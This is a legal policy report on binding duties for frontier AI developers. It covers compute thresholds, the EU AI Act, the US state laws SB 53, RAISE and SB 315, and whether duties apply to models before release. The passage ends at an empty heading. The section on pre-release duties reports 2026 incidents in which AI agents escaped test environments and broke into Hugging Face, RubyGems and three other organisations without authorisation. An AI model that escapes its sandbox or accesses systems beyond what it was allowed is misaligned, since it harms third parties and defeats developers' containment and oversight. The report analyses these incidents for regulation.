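# Binding legal requirements on frontier AI developers: testing, disclosure, labelling and risk classification

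## The laws that bind frontier AI developers

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few companies can afford to train one. For years those companies decided for themselves how to test a model, what to tell the public about it and whom to notify when something went wrong. Since 2023, the European Union, China, South Korea, India and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have turned some of these choices into legal duties.

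Four technical terms help in reading these laws, though no single law uses all of them. A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Red-teaming, which the EU's legislation calls adversarial testing, means deliberately attacking a model to find ways to make it misbehave. Watermarking hides a signal in a text, image or recording so that software can later identify it as AI-generated. Risk classification sorts models, or uses of them, into classes by the harm they could do and attaches heavier duties to the more dangerous classes. Lawmakers mostly classify models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

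### What makes a duty binding

Governments and companies use the language of obligation loosely. In this report, a duty is binding if it has a legal source, such as a statute or regulation, it falls on an identifiable party, and a public authority or court can impose sanctions for a breach. Many serious and detailed promises about AI safety do not meet all three conditions.

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, meets all three criteria. It is a state statute that applies to "frontier developers". KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison of the three American state laws, describes these as developers who have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Attorney General can sue over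 a violation and seek a civil penalty.

The content of the duty is less conventional. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, but does not list the tests the developer must run. The Attorney General can then enforce what the company wrote for itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea behind its title as trusting companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design the safety practices, while giving public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. One weakness of this approach is that a cautious lawyer will draft a vague framework, which is hard to violate.

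The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is harder to classify as binding or voluntary. The European Commission published it in July 2025 for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the EU's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The EU AI Act states these providers' duties broadly. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points to the duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", which leaves a company to guess what would satisfy the regulator. The Code is more specific. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), its safety chapter requires signatories to adopt a risk-management framework, evaluate their models by adversarial testing and other methods, and send the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI providers, a Model Report before release. The overview describes this report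 as mandatory, but it is mandatory only for companies that chose to sign the Code.

No company has to sign the Code. Under *Article 56* of the Act, the AI Office "may invite" providers to adhere to it, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) confirms that a signatory may withdraw at any time. Only companies that volunteer therefore have duties under the Code, and breaking it is not in itself an offence. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 53 of the Act, which covers all GPAI models, or Article 55, which covers those with systemic risk. Both articles apply whether or not a provider has signed the Code.

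Commentators have disagreed about how much legal protection a company gets from signing the Code. Under EU product law, a company that follows an official technical standard is presumed to comply unless an authority shows otherwise. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers this "presumption of conformity" and called it a strong incentive to sign. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, said the same month that the Code does not offer it.

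The law firm was right. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 53*, the consolidated text of July 2026, lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, meaning a European standard drawn up at the Commission's request. The presumption of conformity belongs to providers that comply with such a standard. Paragraph 2 of *Article 55* repeats the rule for models with systemic risk. EU legislators later wrote in recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and creates no duties, but this one agrees with the articles it explains.

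The same 2026 amending regulation removed one way the Code could have become law. Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, and give it "general validity" across the Union. The Commission can still write common rules itself if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, but that is unlikely to happen soon because the Commission endorsed this Code on 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025).

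Signing the Code still has practical value. According to the Commission's FAQ, the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. Providers that don't sign must report the measures they have taken instead, and the Commission expects them to explain why those measures suffice, for instance by comparing them one by one with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code can therefore be the standard for judging even a company that refused to sign it, as Meta did in July 2025.

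The White House Accord on Super Intelligence names companies and sets firm dates, but it is not binding. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence. President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to the accord on 29 September 2026, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) described its standards as voluntary. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI; later accounts name xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead of xAI. The signatories committed to internal controls on their models, independent audits and review by a board-level committee.

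The September text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out those that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

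The Accord clearly identifies who has the duties, but it fails the other two tests because no statute or regulation backs its dates and, as Duball reports, the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A company that has not hired an auditor by New Year's Day will have broken its promise without breaking any law. Lying about it could create liability under the state laws, which forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about risk or compliance. Illinois will make the same promise legally binding from 2028, when its law will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

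### The laws and who made them

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the EU AI Act in 2024. It classifies AI by risk, banning some uses and regulating others, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Article 53 requires every GPAI provider to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and red-team them, mitigate the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act also requires marks and labels on AI-generated content. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, mostly gave businesses more time to meet the rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment and medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force,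 amending the AI Act* (2026) also lists a ban on "nudifier" applications, a short grace period for watermarking and wider powers for the AI Office. The amendment did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

California's legislature passed SB 53 and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. A year earlier, he had vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, which would have imposed heavier duties. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A developer must publish its framework, issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

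New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature had passed a bill that differed substantially from California's, but before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that, KPMG notes, brought many of its provisions into line with SB 53. Like California's law, the act requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents, but they must report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services and on a shorter deadline.

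Illinois's SB 315, enacted in mid-2026, builds on the California and New York laws and adds an annual outside audit, the first such requirement in any state. A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without one. Congress has not passed an equivalent to these three laws, and President Trump opposes one. A 2023 executive order requiring developers to report to the federal government lasted only until January 2025.

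California has a separate law on labelling, the AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024. It covers providers of widely used systems that generate images, video or audio. They must embed a hidden disclosure in what their systems produce, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free tool for checking whether content came from their system.

China regulates through administrative rules, which meet the three tests just as statutes do. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China and make providers responsible for the content their systems generate. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration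 and three other agencies issued measures requiring visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in its metadata. These measures also make the platforms that spread such content partly responsible for checking it.

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended the country's rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The amendment requires services that let people create or share synthetic audio and video to label it and attach lasting metadata. A platform that ignores the rules risks losing its legal immunity for what its users post, and anyone harmed by a post can then sue the platform.

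South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Ministry of Science and ICT administers it. The Act supports the country's AI industry and imposes three kinds of duties: telling people when they are dealing with generative AI and labelling its output; taking extra care with "high-impact" uses such as medicine and lending; and, for models above a compute threshold, assessing and reducing risks throughout the model's life. Developers of models above the threshold must submit the results to the ministry.

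The United Kingdom has no such statute, although the Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the companies behind the most powerful models. Ministers have told Parliament that AI is a general-purpose technology and that most AI systems are best regulated at the point of use, by existing sector regulators. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only with the developers' agreement.

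The table below compares what the laws require. It excludes voluntary codes and duties that apply to particular uses of AI, such as recruitment or medicine. "Partly" marks a narrower or indirect duty. For example, the three state laws on frontier models get a "partly" for testing because they require a developer to follow its own published account of how it assesses risk but do not prescribe any test.

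| Law | Testing | Publication of safety or training information | Reporting to government | Outside audit | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
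| China, generative AI measures | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| China, labelling measures | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| India, intermediary rules | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |

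## Which models and developers are covered

Whether a frontier-AI law covers a company and its models depends mostly on the compute used to train the models. A company whose models all fall below the threshold may have no duties under the law, however capable those models are. A company with one model above the threshold may have many duties for that model but very few for its others.

### The two European classes

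Under the EU AI Act, the first question is whether a model is a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. The Act's definition relies on "significant generality" and gives no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model should count if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the draft threshold was 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that its example models below 10^23, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, were not the sort of model the Act was meant for.

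This threshold is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds it but is not a GPAI model, because it performs only one narrow task. An unusually versatile model can count as a GPAI model even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Providers that release a GPAI model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

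The EU AI Act's upper tier consists of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, a model qualifies if the Commission designates it or if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced GPAI models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The legal test is therefore capability, and the compute threshold determines who bears the burden of proof.

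Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model meets the test or the provider learns that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

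The Commission can also designate a model that no provider has notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and reach. A model is presumed to have a wide reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment but must give new reasons.

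The Act's "high-risk" class is separate from its category of models with systemic risk, despite the similar name. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and GPAI models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis. A small program that sorts CVs can be high-risk even if training it took very little compute, while a model with systemic risk need not be high-risk. If a firm builds a hiring tool on a model with systemic risk, the systemic-risk rules apply to the model's provider and the high-risk rules apply to the companies that supply and use the tool.

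### The American and Korean tests

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets a compute threshold for frontier models and a revenue threshold for large frontier developers. A frontier model is a foundation model (broadly trained, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

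A frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has to publish basic information about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The framework and risk assessment requirements apply only to large developers. Most of the law's requirements therefore apply only to developers that meet both thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. A company with high revenue but no frontier model has no obligations under the law.

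New York and Illinois copied both thresholds. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities. Connecticut also uses both thresholds in a law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

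These tests are narrower than the ones California's legislators began with. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, and separately covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 x 10^25 operations. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53's drafters responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and no longer covering foundation models below the compute threshold.

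South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, which also sets it at 10^26 operations. The safety duties apply only to systems above the threshold that meet further criteria on how advanced and how risky they are.

Laws on labelling and public content base their coverage on the service rather than the number of operations used to train the model, since a cheap model can put as much content online as an expensive one. California's AI Transparency Act covers generative systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, and coverage under the Chinese and Indian rules also depends on the service.

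### From parameters to operations

A common approximation for training compute is

compute = 6 x parameters x training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. The formula multiplies by 6 because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model processes a token and four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust that parameter. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those models the formula counts only the parameters used for that token.

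Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 x (2 x 10^11) x (1.5 x 10^13), or 1.8 x 10^25 operations. This is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but less than a fifth of the American and Korean threshold of 10^26. The developer would need about 83 trillion tokens to cross that higher threshold with a model of the same size.

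The formula covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then have to add the compute they use for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that most language models used to take 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later training, and that this changed with techniques from around September 2024. A developer close to a threshold can therefore no longer leave out the later stages.

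### Distilled and modified models

Distillation further complicates the calculation of training compute. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model, and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. In the EU, the provider must count the original model's compute towards the student's total, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

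SB 53 has no such rule. If the teacher took 3 x 10^26 operations to train and the student 2 x 10^25, the student is far above the European threshold but, on the natural reading of SB 53, well below the Californian one. The Attorney General could argue that the student is a "material modification" of the teacher, but it has its own parameters and its own training run, so the argument looks weak. New York's legislature addressed this problem in the bill it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model where the compute cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's and dropped the distillation clause.

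Other firms modify models they did not train, especially models whose parameters anyone can download. Under the EU guidelines, such a firm becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the model in the worked example, that is 6 x 10^24 operations, or another 5 trillion tokens of training. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A firm that cannot find out the original figure uses a third of 10^25 operations if the model has systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10^23. The new provider's duties cover only its own changes, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, it takes on the full set of duties and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

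The American wording leaves a gap for fine-tuned models. If a start-up fine-tunes a downloadable frontier model with 10^23 operations, the original training run counts towards the total, so the result is still a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up has used a thousandth of the required amount. It is probably not a frontier developer, in which case nobody has to publish a transparency report on the modified version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed form, lacks that phrase and refers only to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which gives a prosecutor a slightly stronger argument that the start-up is covered.

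### The argument for counting operations

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report described training compute thresholds as perhaps the "most attractive option" for policymakers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The argument for these thresholds rests on the premises that models trained with more compute are more capable, that more capable models are more dangerous, and that a developer knows a model's training compute before it knows anything else about the model.

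Compute roughly tracks capability. It combines model size and the amount of training data in a single figure, and among developers using the same methods, a higher figure generally means a better model. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy". The relationship shifts as methods improve. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because, according to Epoch AI, putting extra resources into the later stages of training improved the model more than additional pre-training would have.

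Anthropic then supplied a much larger counterexample. On 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed data on every generation of the company's Claude models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records for capability, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that he attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

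Kaplan also reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. This shows that reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability after pre-training. Total compute may still be informative, because both the American and the European totals include the compute used for reinforcement learning.

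A fixed compute threshold nonetheless becomes a worse measure of capability as training methods improve. Vladimir Nesov guessed at the size of this effect in a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 x 10^26 operations, and techniques that arrived later in 2026 make training three times as efficient, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, which is exactly the statutory threshold.

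A model's capability is a better guide to some harms than to others. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A weak model can do little of this, but among strong models the danger also depends on safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the 10^26 threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. California's legislators acknowledged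 in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

The premise about timing holds up best. A developer cannot know what a model will be able to do until it has trained and tested it, but it has to reserve the chips beforehand. EU legislators relied on this in recital 112 of the Act, which says providers can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the compute threshold. The developer in the worked example would know from its own plan. However, a model that took 9 x 10^25 operations at release can cross the American threshold a year later through further reinforcement learning. The larger weakness is that outsiders don't have the plan. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*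 (2026).

The best reply to these objections is that a threshold only has to identify, early and easily, which developers must examine their models properly, and it doesn't have to measure danger to do that. This defence is reasonable if the law has another way to cover dangerous models that the threshold misses. The EU can designate such models, but the three American states have no equivalent, so the threshold alone determines coverage there.

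Capability tests are the obvious alternative to compute as a trigger for legal duties, and Anthropic wants any agreed limits on frontier development to rest on several of these tests together. Unlike a compute figure, a test result arrives late and depends on how the tester set up the test.

### Claude models below the line

Kaplan's statement raises the awkward legal question of what SB 53 would require of Anthropic if a Claude model led the field and took, say, 6 x 10^25 operations to train.

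The figure seems to be the one the statute requires, since it includes training after pre-training, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification by McCandlish. Anthropic is almost certainly still a frontier developer. Kaplan wrote "most", which leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. One such model is enough, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million.

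But most of the duties concern the developer's "frontier models", and this Claude model is not one.

| Duty under SB 53 | What triggers it | Effect for a Claude model below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish, follow and review a frontier AI framework | Being a large frontier developer | Anthropic needs a framework, but it need not cover this model |
| Make no false statements about compliance with the framework | Being a large frontier developer | Applies to whatever the framework covers |
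| Protect employees who report dangers | Being a frontier developer | Anthropic has the duty whichever models it sells |
| Publish a transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Not required |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Assessing the internal use of frontier models | Not required |
| Report critical safety incidents | An incident involving a frontier model | Encouraged, not required |

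Even the ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk is limited to frontier models, because the statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definitions and have the same coverage. Both also require a disclosure statement, and Illinois requires an annual audit. These extra duties depend on the company's status, although the auditor checks compliance with rules about frontier models.

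Anthropic can apply its framework to every model it makes, and a framework that commits to this would bind it. But a rival that reached the same capability without crossing the 10^26 threshold would not be a frontier developer, so it would have no obligations under the three states' laws, whatever its revenue.

The answer is different in the EU, where a model trained with 6 x 10^25 operations is at six times the threshold and Anthropic has to notify the Commission. Some of the 2026 models may have used less than 10^25, since Anthropic stated that many used "considerably less" than 10^26. Those models would not be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. But a model that matches the most advanced ones has such capabilities whatever its compute, and the Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk.

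### How many models, and who can move the lines

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so counts of models above each compute threshold are all estimates. By mid-2025 outside analysts had put more than 30 models above 10^25, and the number has grown since. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that analysts believed only a few models had crossed 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. Several probably have, but Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to distrust any higher count that assumes every leading model is above the threshold. Models above 10^23 are too numerous, and too often unannounced, for a useful total. Official lists should eventually help, because the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and New York's new office must publish the names of large frontier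 developers that have filed disclosure statements.

The Commission has the strongest power to revise its threshold. Under Article 51, it must amend the figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. South Korea's government can change its decree.

In California, only the legislature can change the definitions. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust them by regulation, but the drafters removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York's office will include any recommendations in its annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois bill would do the same from 2029. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the choice of which companies to cover is one of the decisions that will shape California's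 regime for years.

The statute directs the Department to consider whether developers can determine early and simply if the law covers them, and whether others can verify it. A threshold of 10^26 operations is easy for developers to apply early but hard for others to verify. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover more of the Claude models, along with many less capable models from other developers, and the threshold would need to be lowered again as algorithms improve. A capability test would track the frontier more closely, but developers could not apply it before training.

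## Whether duties apply before a model is released

A model crosses a compute threshold during training, often months before anyone outside the company can use it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Whether a developer has legal duties in the months before release depends on which event triggers each duty.

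The laws use four such events. The first two are the start of training and internal use, when the developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write code. The third is placing on the market, an EU term for the first time a provider supplies a model for distribution or use in the Union "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The fourth is deployment, the usual American term. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, so a single business customer is enough, but giving outsiders access mainly for testing does not count.

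| Duty | Trigger |
|---|---|
| EU: notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | Learning that the model meets the test or will meet it, possibly before training ends |
| EU: documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Placing on the market |
| EU: evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Placing on the market, though the Commission dates the duties from the start of training |
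| California: publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Starting to train a frontier model, if revenue is above the threshold |
| California: send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Internal use |
| California: publish a transparency report | Deployment |
| New York and Illinois: file a disclosure statement | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
| China: assess security and register algorithms | Offering a service to the public |
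| South Korea: assess and reduce risks | Training above the threshold, plus further criteria |

The third row is the one in dispute, and two incidents in the summer of 2026 turned the dispute into a practical matter.

### The break-ins during testing

During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that two OpenAI models powered the agents. OpenAI's later technical report said that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, highlights this detail because it raises the question of whether the AI Act applies to such a model.

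*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations the same summer. The AI Office has sent both companies requests for information. Its power to go further depends on whether the Act gave them any duties while they were testing.

### The case that testing is out of reach

Lawyers who think the Act's duties do not apply before a model is released start from Article 2(1)(a), which sets out whom the Act binds. The article distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which combine models with the software and tools that let people use them. It binds providers that place an AI system on the market or put one into service, but for GPAI models it mentions only placing on the market.

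The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that comes before a model is placed on the market. Recital 25, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends that exclusion beyond pure science to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity".

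The last premise, a factual one, is that OpenAI had kept its research model in-house and so had not placed it on the market. If that is right, the model was not a GPAI model under the Act, the evaluation was not a regulated activity, and Article 55 did not require OpenAI to do anything about either.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped. Zhang Ying, writing in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), concludes from the Act's definitions that the drafters pictured a model as a finished product. She is less certain than Scannell that the Act doesn't apply, and thinks there is real room for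 interpretation.

The European Commission's public Q&A page, *Scope and objectives*, supports the view that duties do not apply before release. It describes research, development and prototyping before release as "not subject to this regulation".

### The Commission's reading and the Code

The Commission's main reply is that the duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, which starts before release. Freshfields notes that, under Recitals 114 and 115 of the Act, providers of models with systemic risk should assess risks and maintain cybersecurity throughout the model's lifecycle. In its 2025 guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission said this lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". It repeated the position after the break-ins, telling Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are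 Enough*, that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

This reply relies on a lifecycle duty, which determines how far back a provider's responsibility reaches once the Act covers a model. Whether the Act covers a model that the provider has never placed on the market is a separate question, and Pistillo warns against confusing the two. The sensible way to read the provisions together is that a provider who releases a model must be able to show that it also managed the risks during training. If the provider drops the model after a bad test, the duty does not apply because the model was never released.

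Even that reading has a difficulty, because nobody has settled which activities Article 2(8) exempts. Pistillo lists three candidates: early experiments and planning, pre-training, and later stages such as reinforcement learning and safety training. If all of them are exempt, the exemption covers the period in which the Commission says the duties have already begun.

The Code of Practice is more explicit. Signatories undertake to assess and mitigate systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development, before they place the model on the market. They also promise to go ahead with development only if they judge the risks acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether the companies are keeping these commitments. That would be useful,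 and a signatory would find it awkward to argue that testing is outside the AI Office's remit, but the code is voluntary and cannot widen the scope of the regulation it belongs to.

### Earlier versions of the same model

The better reply is to dispute the factual premise. Under the Commission's guidelines, anything the original provider does to a model after the large pre-training run is part of that model's lifecycle, whether before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the rule as "never a new model". The one-third compute test for modified models applies only when other firms make the changes.

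Suppose a developer finishes a pre-training run in January, starts selling the model in Europe in June and keeps training it with reinforcement learning. In September it tests a much stronger version, which breaks into another company's systems. Under the guidelines, the September version is the same model that went on sale in June. The exclusion in Article 3(63) covers only models used for research "before" they are placed on the market, so it stopped applying in June, and Article 55 applied throughout the test.

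If the developer had instead begun a fresh pre-training run in July and tested that model in September, the exclusion would still apply because no version of that model would be on the market. This would be true even if the two models were equally capable and the break-ins were identical.

Many models under test will resemble the first example because, as Zhang observes, developers almost always build a frontier model from an existing one by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For OpenAI's research model, the answer depends on which pre-training run it came from. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, and a judge might doubt that a model with months of further training and very different abilities is still the same product.

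*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One would expect this difference if coverage depends on the history of the particular model.

### What the Commission says it will do

A Commission official told Euronews on condition of anonymity that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the incident would count as having such an impact.

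This is reasonable as policy, but the Act's text gives it little support. Scannell's objection is strongest here because the Act defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face by breaking into its systems.

The Commission has nonetheless treated one testing incident as falling under the Act. Soares reported in September that the Commission had acknowledged OpenAI's failure to submit a required report about an incident in May, when the company's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, also believes the AI Office has the powers it needs, including powers to obtain access to models and order mitigation. But he spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market",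 which does not settle whether the Act covers models before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on models still in testing, and no court has ruled on the question.

### Internal use in the American state laws

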